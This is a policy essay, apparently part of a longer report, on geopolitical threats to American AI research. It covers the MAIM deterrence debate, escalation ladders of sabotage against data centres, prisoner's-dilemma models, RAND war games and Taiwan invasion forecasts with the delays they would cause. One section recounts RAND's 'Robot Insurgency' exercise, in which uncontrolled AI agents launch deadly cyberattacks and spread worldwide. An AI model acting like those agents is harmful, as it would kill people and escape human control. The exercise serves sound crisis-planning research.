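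*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) sets out the argument for the case where the United States leads. The third premise below comes from *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends the theory.

1. The first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others.
2. China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it.
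3. China is able to sabotage an American project before it succeeds.
4. The United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China.
5. Therefore both countries hold back from a bid for dominance, and neither attacks.

In support of the third premise, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. They also call security at most labs lax and say a powerful state could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years.

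A state would start with mild attacks, which give its rival a chance to back down, and move to harsher ones if those fail. The delays in this table are the estimates given earlier for comparable losses.

| Step | Example | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Stealing a lab's methods | None directly |
| Covert sabotage | Destroying a fifth of one lab's compute | About a month for that lab |
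| Open cyberattack | Cutting a data centre's power for a few days | A few days |
| Physical attack | Destroying a campus with 30% of a lab's chips and space for half its new ones | 3 to 7 months for that lab |
| Wider hostilities | Blocking 90% of new chips for a year | 4 to 7 months for every American lab |

Wildeford and Delaney object that the original proposal does not make clear whether it predicts how states will behave or recommends how they should. The difference matters for estimating risk because states might be wise to agree on inspections and limits, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, without being likely to do so.

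### Whether a lead could become decisive

Wildeford and Delaney doubt the first premise. If AI improves gradually and China stays about six months behind, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. China could also steal the finished model, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to deter a country with superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow suddenly if AI took over AI research completely, a process they call an intelligence recursion. They note that most frontier companies are planning for this.

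The evidence from 2026 is inconclusive. If progress has doubled in pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, an eight-month lead now gives as much of an advantage as a sixteen-month lead used to. That is a big advantage, but not obviously enough to disable another country's nuclear weapons. Chinese labs have also stayed within three to eight months of the frontier so far, despite the faster pace.

### Whether a rival would see it coming

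To stop a decisive project, a rival also has to know that it exists. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a developer might hide its work in concealed data centres or spread it over many sites. Even if the developer worked openly, an outsider might misjudge how dangerous the model was.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to prevent the development of superintelligence, makes a similar objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they keep improving models after the main training has finished. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from a distance.

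Google DeepMind's seemingly conflicting accounts of how much AI speeds up its own research show how hard it could be for outsiders to judge a lab's progress. But spies may see more than the public does. If Harris and Harris are right that China has penetrated every American frontier lab, the Chinese government could already know a lot about the labs' research.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the theory for RAND, an American research organisation. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the paper warns, among other things, that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early. They accept the danger but attribute it to the race to superintelligence, which they say would create it even without MAIM. They want states to reduce it by verifying where chips are and inspecting data centres.

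MIRI considers it circular to rely on threats of sabotage to obtain inspections, because without inspections a state could not tell when to carry out the threat. The state might have to threaten something unrelated to AI instead, and governments have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor visibility makes any such race dangerous. But whether the race or the theory is to blame makes little difference to a forecast of attacks on American research. A rival with poor visibility might attack a harmless project or miss a decisive one, so sabotage may not come when the theory predicts.

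### Whether sabotage buys enough time

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project. Developers monitor a model's performance during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Malware would have to reach many kinds of hardware under different operators, and staff could switch off the power once they noticed it. By MIRI's figure, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. It would also be hard to hit enough sites with missiles, and a strike would reveal who fired them.

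MIRI's essay adds some evidence from tabletop exercises about the AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both down, but the writer had never seen sabotage halt AI development. The sample is small, as the essay says.

Slowing a project may not be enough to deter anyone from starting it. Let V be the value a government puts on winning the race, c the cost of trying, including the danger of escalation, and q the chance that sabotage stops the attempt. A government that simply weighs the averages will go ahead if:

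(1 − q) × V > c

If winning the AI race is worth 20 times the cost of trying, trying remains worthwhile unless sabotage stops more than 95% of attempts. MIRI points out that governments often dislike large gambles, so sabotage that succeeds less often might still deter them. But leaders who expect a rival to dominate them if they hold back may take risks they would otherwise refuse.

Rehman and colleagues raise a related problem, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack. If the state would lose nothing else in the attack, it may as well continue the programme and hope the attack fails.

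Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. If rivals tie their threats to the most dangerous methods, such as recursive self-improvement, a developer may choose safer ones. Defending a project against attack also takes money and effort away from research. A country that continued anyway would show hostile intent, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures.

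That reply is a reasonable defence of the policy. It also implies that American labs could lose time to security work even if nobody attacked them.

If China's goal were to catch up, it would have to slow every American frontier lab by roughly its own lag, which is three to eight months for public models. Destroying one campus would not be enough, because the other labs would keep working. Of the attacks in the table, only a long interruption to the chip supply comes close to causing that much delay. A government that took the theory seriously might therefore care more about Taiwan's chip factories than about any data centre in Virginia.

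### Whether red lines can be clear

A nuclear launch is an unmistakable signal to retaliate, but AI development has no equivalent signal. Wildeford and Delaney compare AI development to slicing a salami, because a country could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and considers the three about red lines to be MAIM's greatest weakness. A state must be unable to take the forbidden step without crossing the line, its rival must be able to monitor the line, and both must understand where it is.

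Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. MIRI thinks this is about as late as a state could react. By then the same models would already be doing legitimate programming work, and a company could quickly switch them to research. Hendrycks and Khoja cite David Abecassis's objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks, and reply that most projections put it at months to years, long enough for a rival to respond.

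People still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind in October 2026, and AI made the other 12% or so alone. Few people would call that fully automated research, but it is hard to say what percentage would count.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could start with vague limits on AI and clarify them through talks. If the talks failed, a mild first attack would show that a rival had gone too far. American generals have been similarly vague about cyberattacks. They have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no country has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

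Such talks have some basis, since AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). But relying on a mild attack to send a message looks dangerous. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine 2026) describes a private crisis simulation in which the American team believed it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing to fight. If a message meant to be peaceful can be misread that badly, a message sent through sabotage could easily be misread too.

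MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the advanced chips or large concentrations of compute that frontier AI needs. Outsiders can monitor these more easily than a model's capabilities. But such a line would stop useful AI as well as dangerous AI. It would also forbid things American labs do every day, and they would have to give up most of their current plans to comply.

### Whether attacks would escalate

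Wildeford and Delaney use the same American nuclear threat to argue against MAIM. The 2018 review of American nuclear policy said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather accept the risks of American superintelligence than risk that response, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even riskier than a cyberattack.

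This weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's example. If a vague nuclear threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter the attacks that MAIM depends on. It is unclear whether the threat covers AI data centres, which the American government does not treat as a separate critical sector. An attacker might therefore think, perhaps wrongly, that a data centre is safer to hit than the grid.

Another reason MIRI expects the threats to grow is that sabotage may only delay a project. A state that wants to stop the project would then have to threaten further punishment, perhaps against targets unrelated to AI. Threats of punishment are generally less stable than measures that make an attempt fail.

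Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits the country seeking total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They also think the alternatives are worse. Without an agreed ladder of milder attacks, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

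Few governments yet see it that way, since training a model is an ordinary commercial activity and bombing a data centre is an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as security officials grasp what superintelligence would mean. They could be right, but the change has not happened yet, so their prediction is weak evidence for an attack in the next year or two.

MIRI asks why states are not already using threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress. The theory's supporters could answer that no project has come close enough to superintelligence. Its critics could answer that governments don't believe the premises or fear escalation. Both answers fit the record so far, and so would secret sabotage.

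The critics have the stronger case on whether MAIM would keep the peace. MAIM's weakest premises concern timing and restraint, and a rival could believe only the first two premises and still attack. American labs could be in more danger if the threat of sabotage fails to deter a race than if it succeeds.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing the threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Two other RAND analysts, Frelinger and Mueller, also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

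### Sabotage as a prisoner's dilemma

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race mathematically, with the United States and China as the two players. The first version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This thought experiment came out of RAND in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

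The numbers below are invented to show the logic. In each pair, the American payoff comes first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Sabotage gives the United States a higher payoff whatever China does. The United States gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China sabotages. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

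Root also finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth but that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its policy alone. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike to the model makes the incentives even more competitive.

Playing repeated rounds often helps people cooperate, but the fear of later punishment may be too weak in a race that one side might win before the next round. Suppose that any sabotage ends cooperation for good. With the numbers above, a player who sabotages gains one point now and loses one point in every later round, so cooperation lasts only if the next round matters at least half as much as this one. It matters less if the race might end first.

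Root finds that cooperation is possible again when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. In the invented example, suppose any sabotage sets off a hostile race, and the added risk of disaster lowers each side's payoff by two points. If China holds back, sabotage now gives the United States 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets by holding back too. Mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual sabotage is also stable, because a country that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Which outcome results depends on what each side expects the other to do.

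These models show that two sensible governments could end up sabotaging each other even though neither wanted that result. Because the modeller chooses the payoffs, the models cannot show that real governments will do so. A leader who thinks sabotage would probably start a war would assign it a far lower payoff than the modeller did.

### What would drive a preventive attack

A preventive attack is one meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) develop a framework of variables that make such attacks more or less tempting, apply it to AGI, and examine three scenarios for how the temptation could lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives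 the same overall judgement.

Four of the variables concern what leaders believe, which matters more than whether they are right. The newsletter Import AI quotes RAND's finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last.

AI has advanced so quickly in 2026 that rapid change is more plausible now than when Burdette and Demelash wrote, but a lasting advantage is less plausible while Chinese labs stay within months of the frontier.

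According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty may make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it may also deter leaders from taking a great risk when they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is.

This leaves people who advise governments in what Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes as a trap. Leaders need to understand how powerful AI might become in order to prepare for it, but the same knowledge could persuade them that a rival's project is worth attacking. If they are kept uninformed, they might first learn how powerful AI is during a crisis and have no plan.

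Burdette and Demelash also find that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one. That seems plausible. A country that already has AGI knows the technology works and may have better weapons because of it, while a country that is behind has to take a large risk based on a guess.

The finding implies that, as long as American labs lead, an American attack on a Chinese project is more likely than a Chinese attack on an American one. American research would still be at risk, because China could retaliate against data centres or the supply of chips.

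### Taiwan as a target

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that American export controls have weakened Taiwan's "silicon shield". Many people have long thought that the chip industry protects the island, because a Chinese attack would cut off chips that China also needs. But the fewer advanced Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it loses if the factories close, while the United States would lose the basis of its lead in AI.

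If Chinese leaders decided that an American AI breakthrough was near and that their own labs could not keep up, they might see an attack on Taiwan as a way both to bring the island under Beijing's control and to slow American AI.

The advantage would shrink as TSMC built up its factories abroad. In August 2025 Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. They worried that China would decide its opportunity was passing and act before then. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year. The United States and Taiwan both hold presidential elections in 2028.

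Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also give several reasons for doubt:

- Taiwan is above all a political question for Beijing, and AI would only add to motives it already has.
- China's economy is fragile, and its armed forces have little combat experience and have gone through corruption scandals.
- Chinese leaders may think Americans exaggerate how close AGI is. China seems more interested in putting AI to use in areas such as robotics.

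Outsiders can't easily check the last point, because China's political system is so closed.

Events since then have left the window open, because TSMC still has no packaging plant in production in Arizona.

The likely gain for China looks modest next to the risk. A year-long loss of 90% of new chips would probably set American labs back by four to seven months, about as far as China currently lags behind them. Chinese labs might catch up, but only if they maintained their own pace through a war, and they would have fewer new American models to learn from. The gain would be much larger if the war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, but China would also lose the use of them.

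A government is unlikely to start a war with the United States over a few months of progress in AI unless it believes those months will decide who dominates the world. Burdette and Demelash's framework treats that belief as the most dangerous. Without that belief, the AI motive might affect the timing of an attack that China was considering for other reasons, or make Chinese commanders more willing to destroy the factories.

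### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's exercises test how American officials might react to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, the first held in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council, who had to advise the president on how to respond.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and critical infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control launched the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

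The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The participants thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China for close cooperation. A wrong guess in the first days could therefore cause a confrontation over Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made, even if China had done nothing.

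The exercise also showed how Washington might disrupt its own AI industry. Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. A lab could lose access to its compute because officials were unsure whether its systems were safe. Participants wanted more precise ways to shut down dangerous systems, but they did not know which systems those were or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the companies that ran them.

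They also found that the government lacked a detailed plan and could not analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. Much of the expertise is in the labs, so officials might need help from the companies whose data centres they were cutting off.

These findings are useful because they identify problems the government can fix in advance. Smith and colleagues expect much of American policy on AGI to develop in response to crises, but an exercise lets officials discover that a plan is missing before they need it. According to War on the Rocks, much of the value of war games in general is in how and why players reach a decision, which is why organisers question the players afterwards.

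### Why games do not yield probabilities

The Robot Insurgency results cannot show how likely a rogue AI attack is, because RAND wrote the attack into the scenario. They also do not give a reliable estimate of how often officials would blame China. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 were in one of the four groups. In another group, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

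The Republic of Agora (2024) republished the results of a set of war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The invasion force faced defeat in twelve games, and in seven the Chinese team recommended using nuclear weapons. Three of those seven ended in a global catastrophe after the American team attacked Chinese cities or other civilian targets. According to the report, these results should not be used to infer the probability of nuclear use.

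The twelve games are not a random sample of real crises. The designers decided how the war began and what the players could do, and a player who recommends a nuclear attack does not have to face the consequences. Even if the sample were random, it is so small that the observed rate of seven in twelve, or 58%, could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 85%.

A war game's outcome can also depend on who is playing. Running a game several times and averaging the results removes some of the effect of players' quirks but never all of it, according to War on the Rocks, and each run costs money. Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, usually has four teams representing governments and AI companies and takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). One lesson its players draw is that AI can develop in very different ways.

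AI players would make it much cheaper to repeat a game. League and Dawson (2026) tried this in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, using a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. But language models have biases from their training, and their answers change with the wording of the instructions. A thousand runs would precisely measure how one model plays, but Xi or an American president could act quite differently.

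## What forecasters estimate, and how far to trust them

Forecasters estimate probabilities for the wars and bans that game designers write into their scenarios. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an early attempt to do this for AI. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less, and it multiplies ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of reaching it by 2043. Five of the ten concern the technology, and the other five concern events that could derail it.

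### The derailment estimates of 2023

| Cause of derailment | Chance of avoiding it | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | A guess; people would fear for their jobs and safety |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | A guess; an early AGI might warn against going further |
| War | 70% | 40% chance of a severe war, 75% chance that it delays AGI past 2042 |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% for natural pandemics and 95% for engineered ones |
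| Economic depression | 95% | 10% chance of a depression, half of which would cause a long enough delay |

The chance of avoiding all five is the product:

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38

That leaves a 62% chance that at least one of them delays AGI past the deadline. Most of that risk comes from regulation and war, the two most relevant to geopolitics. The chance that at least one of those two causes such a delay is 51%.

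Every figure assumes a world that is otherwise on course to reach transformative AGI by 2043, which matters most for the war estimates. Without that assumption, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have leaned towards about 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They raised the combined figure to 40% because the prospect of a rival reaching AGI would give governments a new reason to fight. They also expected AGI to arrive near the end of the period if it arrived at all, so a delay of a few years could push it past 2043. They add that readers who expect AGI within five or ten years may want to cut the derailment odds substantially.

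The war estimate relies heavily on forecasts about Taiwan. In July 2021, six superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave a median 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. If the yearly risk stays the same, the chance over 15 years is 1 − 0.86³, or 36%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also derived a 15-year risk of 71% from polls in which about 8% of international relations scholars predicted a conflict in the coming year. They mistakenly treated that share as a yearly probability. If every scholar thought the chance of war was 10%, none of them would predict a war, and the same method would give a risk of zero.

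### Objections to the estimates

Critics online pointed out that such events tend to occur together. A war over Taiwan might well cause a depression, and multiplying the two risks as if they were independent would count some of the same futures twice. The two forecasters answered that each of their figures was already conditional on the earlier ones. If the five derailments always occurred together, the chance of avoiding them all would be 70%, the same as the chance of avoiding the most likely one, so the answer lies between 38% and 70%.

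Another critic pointed out that the forecasters assume a massive expansion of chip production before they account for a war, and that Taiwan would matter much less with that many new factories. The forecasters agreed and said they might have relied too heavily on today's distribution of production. This criticism matters more for 2040 than for 2028, because chips made in Arizona still went to Taiwan for packaging in mid-2026.

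One critic asked why the calculation seemed to assume that a war would make AGI impossible rather than delay it. The forecasters replied that they had counted only wars that would push AGI past the deadline, and that most wars would not. They expected the loss of TSMC to delay AGI by a few years. Their 30% estimate therefore depends on the date in the contest question, and it is not the chance of a one-year delay or of any other particular setback.

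The list of events is also one-sided, with five that could slow AI and none that could speed it up. One critic added an arms race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI and an investment boom, giving each a 5% chance. This raised the estimated chance of transformative AGI by 2043 from 0.4% to about 14%. The forecasters said that adding such events was very reasonable.

A war between China and Taiwan could slow AI development by damaging chip supply, or speed it up, since governments might spend heavily on military AI. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a tiny play-money market, put the chance that this spending would outweigh the damage to chip supply at 18%. So few people took part that the estimate is little more reliable than one person's guess.

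AI has since advanced much faster than the technical half of the forecast implied. The forecast gave its five technical steps a combined probability of about 1%. The steps included inventing the necessary algorithms (60%) and getting running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person (16%). By the first half of 2026, AI agents could succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about two working weeks. The forecast's odds now look far too low for work done on a computer, but that judgment doesn't extend to cheap and capable robots, which were another of the steps.

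Faster progress also leaves less time for a war to interrupt it. If the risk is spread evenly, a 40% chance over 20 years is about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. But if AGI is what makes war more likely, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued, much of the risk could fall in the last few years before AGI arrives.

### A war that has nothing to do with AI

China's leaders may attack Taiwan before they have thought much about AGI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* (Sosis, 2026) argues that AI forecasts mostly ignore this possibility. When they include a conflict, AI is usually the cause. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Chinese leaders consider an invasion or blockade because the United States has more compute. In another scenario, China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

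China has other reasons to act against Taiwan, and it is preparing by building special barges for landing troops and holding exercises around the island that could turn quickly into a blockade. Xi Jinping was 72 when Sosis wrote and might want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. Leaving such a war out of forecasts made sense when many forecasters expected an AI takeoff in about 2027. It makes less sense if superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, as some of the people behind *AI 2027* had come to expect.

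Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those people, objected that this gave a misleading picture of their views. Sosis then added that their models still gave a substantial probability to superintelligence before 2030, and that anyone confident in such an early date should give the argument less weight. The rapid progress of 2026 strengthens Kokotajlo's case, though a war in 2028 could still come before superintelligence.

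Sosis quoted odds from Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. In the first half of 2026, bettors there put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Sosis thought the first figure might be a bit high and had bet accordingly. Neither market appeared to count a blockade as an invasion.

Forecasters can reasonably leave war out of a model if they say they have done so and estimate how likely a war is. Sosis had rarely seen AI forecasters take these steps, and found no mention of a conflict in the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts. The models described earlier also leave out war. Whitfill and colleagues model only a gradual slowdown in compute, and the AI Futures Project's estimates cover only delays that companies or governments choose. An AGI date from either model is therefore best read as assuming that chip supplies continue.

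### Recent odds of an invasion or a blockade

Forecasts about Taiwan cover different periods, so the last column below converts each into a rough yearly chance by assuming a constant risk.

| Forecast | Event | Chance | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, July 2021 | Conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years | 14% | 3% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Invasion by 2030 | 29% | 5% |
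| Metaculus, May 2023 | Blockade by 2030 | 35% | 6% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Invasion by 2028 | 12% | 4–6% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island within six months | 1% | 2% |
| Manifold, first half of 2026 | Invasion before 2030 | 37% | 11–12% |
| Polymarket, May 2026 | Offensive to take any inhabited Taiwanese territory by the end of 2027 | 18% | 11% |

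Metaculus is a site that combines many people's forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected its 2023 figures, and the 2025 figure comes from a question casens (2022) posted there. The RAND number is the consensus forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, and the six months it covered passed without an attack.

The forecasts cover different events as well as different dates. Under the rules of Polymarket, where people bet real money, the start of a Chinese offensive to take even one inhabited island would count. Taiwan governs several small islands close to the Chinese coast, and China could seize one without damaging a chip factory. Some of the 18% therefore covers events that would do American labs little direct harm.

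Assuming a constant yearly risk is also a simplification. Forecasters answering casens' question gave a probability of only 0.5% for 2026, so they expected the danger to rise by 2028.

Recent forecasts of a blockade alone are harder to find than forecasts of an invasion. *The Latent Military Realities of the Coming Taiwan Crisis* describes a blockade as significantly more likely than a full-scale invasion. Metaculus forecasts from 2023 showed a smaller gap, with a blockade at 35% and an invasion at 29%. Adding these figures would overstate the chance of at least one happening, because China might start with a blockade and then invade. The chance of either matters more to AI labs than the chance of an invasion alone, since both could cut off their supply of chips.

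### What American officials and China specialists expect

American officials have become less worried that China will invade Taiwan in 2027. According to Polymarket's summary, the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment in March 2026 said China was not committed to invading in 2027. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that in October officials considered an invasion before 2028 unlikely. Anti-corruption campaigns had held back China's armed forces, and Beijing hoped for a better result in Taiwan's 2028 election.

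The Jerusalem Post's *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say* reports that Beijing may increasingly consider force after that election if the Democratic Progressive Party, which favours a separate Taiwan, wins a fourth consecutive term. Both articles describe the same officials' view, so they count as one piece of evidence. "Unlikely" is also vague enough to fit either the 2% or the 11% in the table.

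Outside specialists mostly agree that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is unlikely in the near term. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* quotes the analyst Amanda Hsiao, who said in March that the purge of senior commanders had effectively ruled out an invasion for at least two years. In May the Economist Intelligence Unit also called a deliberate invasion unlikely, mainly because the United States might intervene.

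China could still go to war with a weak army. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, points out that Mao sent light infantry against much stronger American forces in Korea, and fought India in 1962 just after a terrible famine. In both cases he believed China faced an immediate threat. ICDS expects Xi to hold back in the coming years unless Taiwan declares independence or tests Beijing's other red lines. If that is right, the risk depends heavily on Taipei's decisions, which are no easier to forecast than Beijing's.

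### Working out an expected delay

Multiplying the yearly chance of a cut-off by the delay it would cause gives an average. If the chance is 5% a year and the delay is 24 months:

0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months a year

A delay of 24 months is a severe case. The equations used earlier gave a delay of 12 to 18 months for a two-year loss of 90% of new chips, so a 24-month delay would require a longer interruption or additional damage. The yearly chances in the table range from the lowest estimate above to roughly the highest. The delays range from 5 months, for a blockade that lasts a year, to 36 months, for a war that destroys the factories.

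| Yearly chance | Chance within five years | Average if the delay is 5 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.1 months a year | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 11% | 44% | 0.55 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

Doubling either the probability or the delay doubles the average, so the more uncertain of the two matters more. The delay varies about sevenfold across the table and the probability about fivefold, so the delay matters slightly more. It is also easier to study and to change. People in California have little influence over Xi's intentions, but a chip packaging plant in Arizona would shorten the delay whatever he decides.

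The bottom right corner of the table is probably too pessimistic, because the more likely events, such as a blockade or the seizure of a small island, are also less destructive. Suppose each year there is a 4% chance of losing 5 months to a blockade and a 1% chance of losing 36 months to a war. The total chance of a cut-off is still 5%, but the average loss is 0.56 months a year, less than half of the 1.2 in the first example. The war accounts for nearly two thirds of that average, although it is only a quarter as likely as the blockade.

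An average loss of 1.2 months a year is a poor description of what would happen, because the labs would lose nothing in 19 years out of 20 and two years in the other. A steady loss of 1.2 months a year would leave most of the American lead over China in place for some time. But a single loss of 24 months would wipe out a lead of three to eight months, unless the war slowed Chinese labs just as much. The 23% chance of a cut-off within five years is therefore more useful than the average for judging who would lead.

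### How good the forecasters' records are

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most but were also too low. For example, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and reports that they had reached 94% by September.

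Those errors affect estimates of the chance that a war interrupts AI research before it reaches a given milestone. If forecasters keep expecting AI milestones later than they happen, they will also overestimate how much time there is for a war to start first. The errors don't show that superforecasters are wrong about Taiwan, because they came from underestimating a fast trend that was already under way, while starting a war is a single decision.

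Experts on international politics do not have an obviously better record. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tested political experts over many years, found that their forecasts were often little better than chance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders trusted the scholars' polls partly because a three-to-one majority had correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That is impressive, but it is only one success, and Russian troops were already massing at the border.

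Even good forecasters can disagree widely about a rare event. In early October 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%. Six weeks later, another group, Good Judgment, put it at 5%. The danger may have fallen during those six weeks, but probably not by two thirds. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, which is consistent with both forecasts.

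Prediction markets reward people for being right, but the Taiwan markets are thin and slow to pay out. By May 2026 traders had bet only $574,823 on Polymarket's invasion question. At a price of 18%, someone betting against an invasion paid 82 cents to win a dollar about 19 months later. Someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would do better with the bet only if they thought the chance of invasion was below about 11%. Sceptics may therefore have left the price at 18% even though they believed it was too high.

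Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe another weakness of markets on unlikely events. At a price of 5%, people who disagree must put up $19 to offset each dollar from someone trying to push the price up. At 18% they must put up about $4.60, which is still a lot to tie up for a modest return.

The greatest difficulty is the lack of past cases. The five years covered by the superforecasters' forecast ended in July 2026 without a war. That outcome is consistent with their estimate of 14%, but also with the 34% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders derived from the scholars' polls. It was only 1.3 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one.

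According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, China and Taiwan have kept an unofficial ceasefire since 1979. If the yearly risk had been constant and above about 6%, 47 years of peace would have had less than a 5% chance. The 11% a year that Manifold and Polymarket imply therefore makes sense only if the risk is now much higher than before. China's military build-up is a good reason to think it has grown, but the record of peace is too short to show by how much. It would take more than 50 years of peace to distinguish a yearly risk of 3% from one of 8% with reasonable confidence, and the armed forces on both sides would change completely in that time.

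## Whether slower American research would be more or less dangerous

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a blockade of Taiwan, and modelers can estimate how many months it would delay research, but neither estimate shows whether the delay would harm anyone outside the industry. Some people fear that slower American research would let China take control of a decisive technology. Others, including many employees of the leading labs, want the United States to prepare to slow the research on purpose.

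### Absolute and relative delay

A developer's absolute delay is how much later it reaches a capability than it otherwise would have. Its relative delay is how much ground it loses to a rival. The two differ if the rival slows down as well. Chinese labs probably would slow down if American labs did, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier*.

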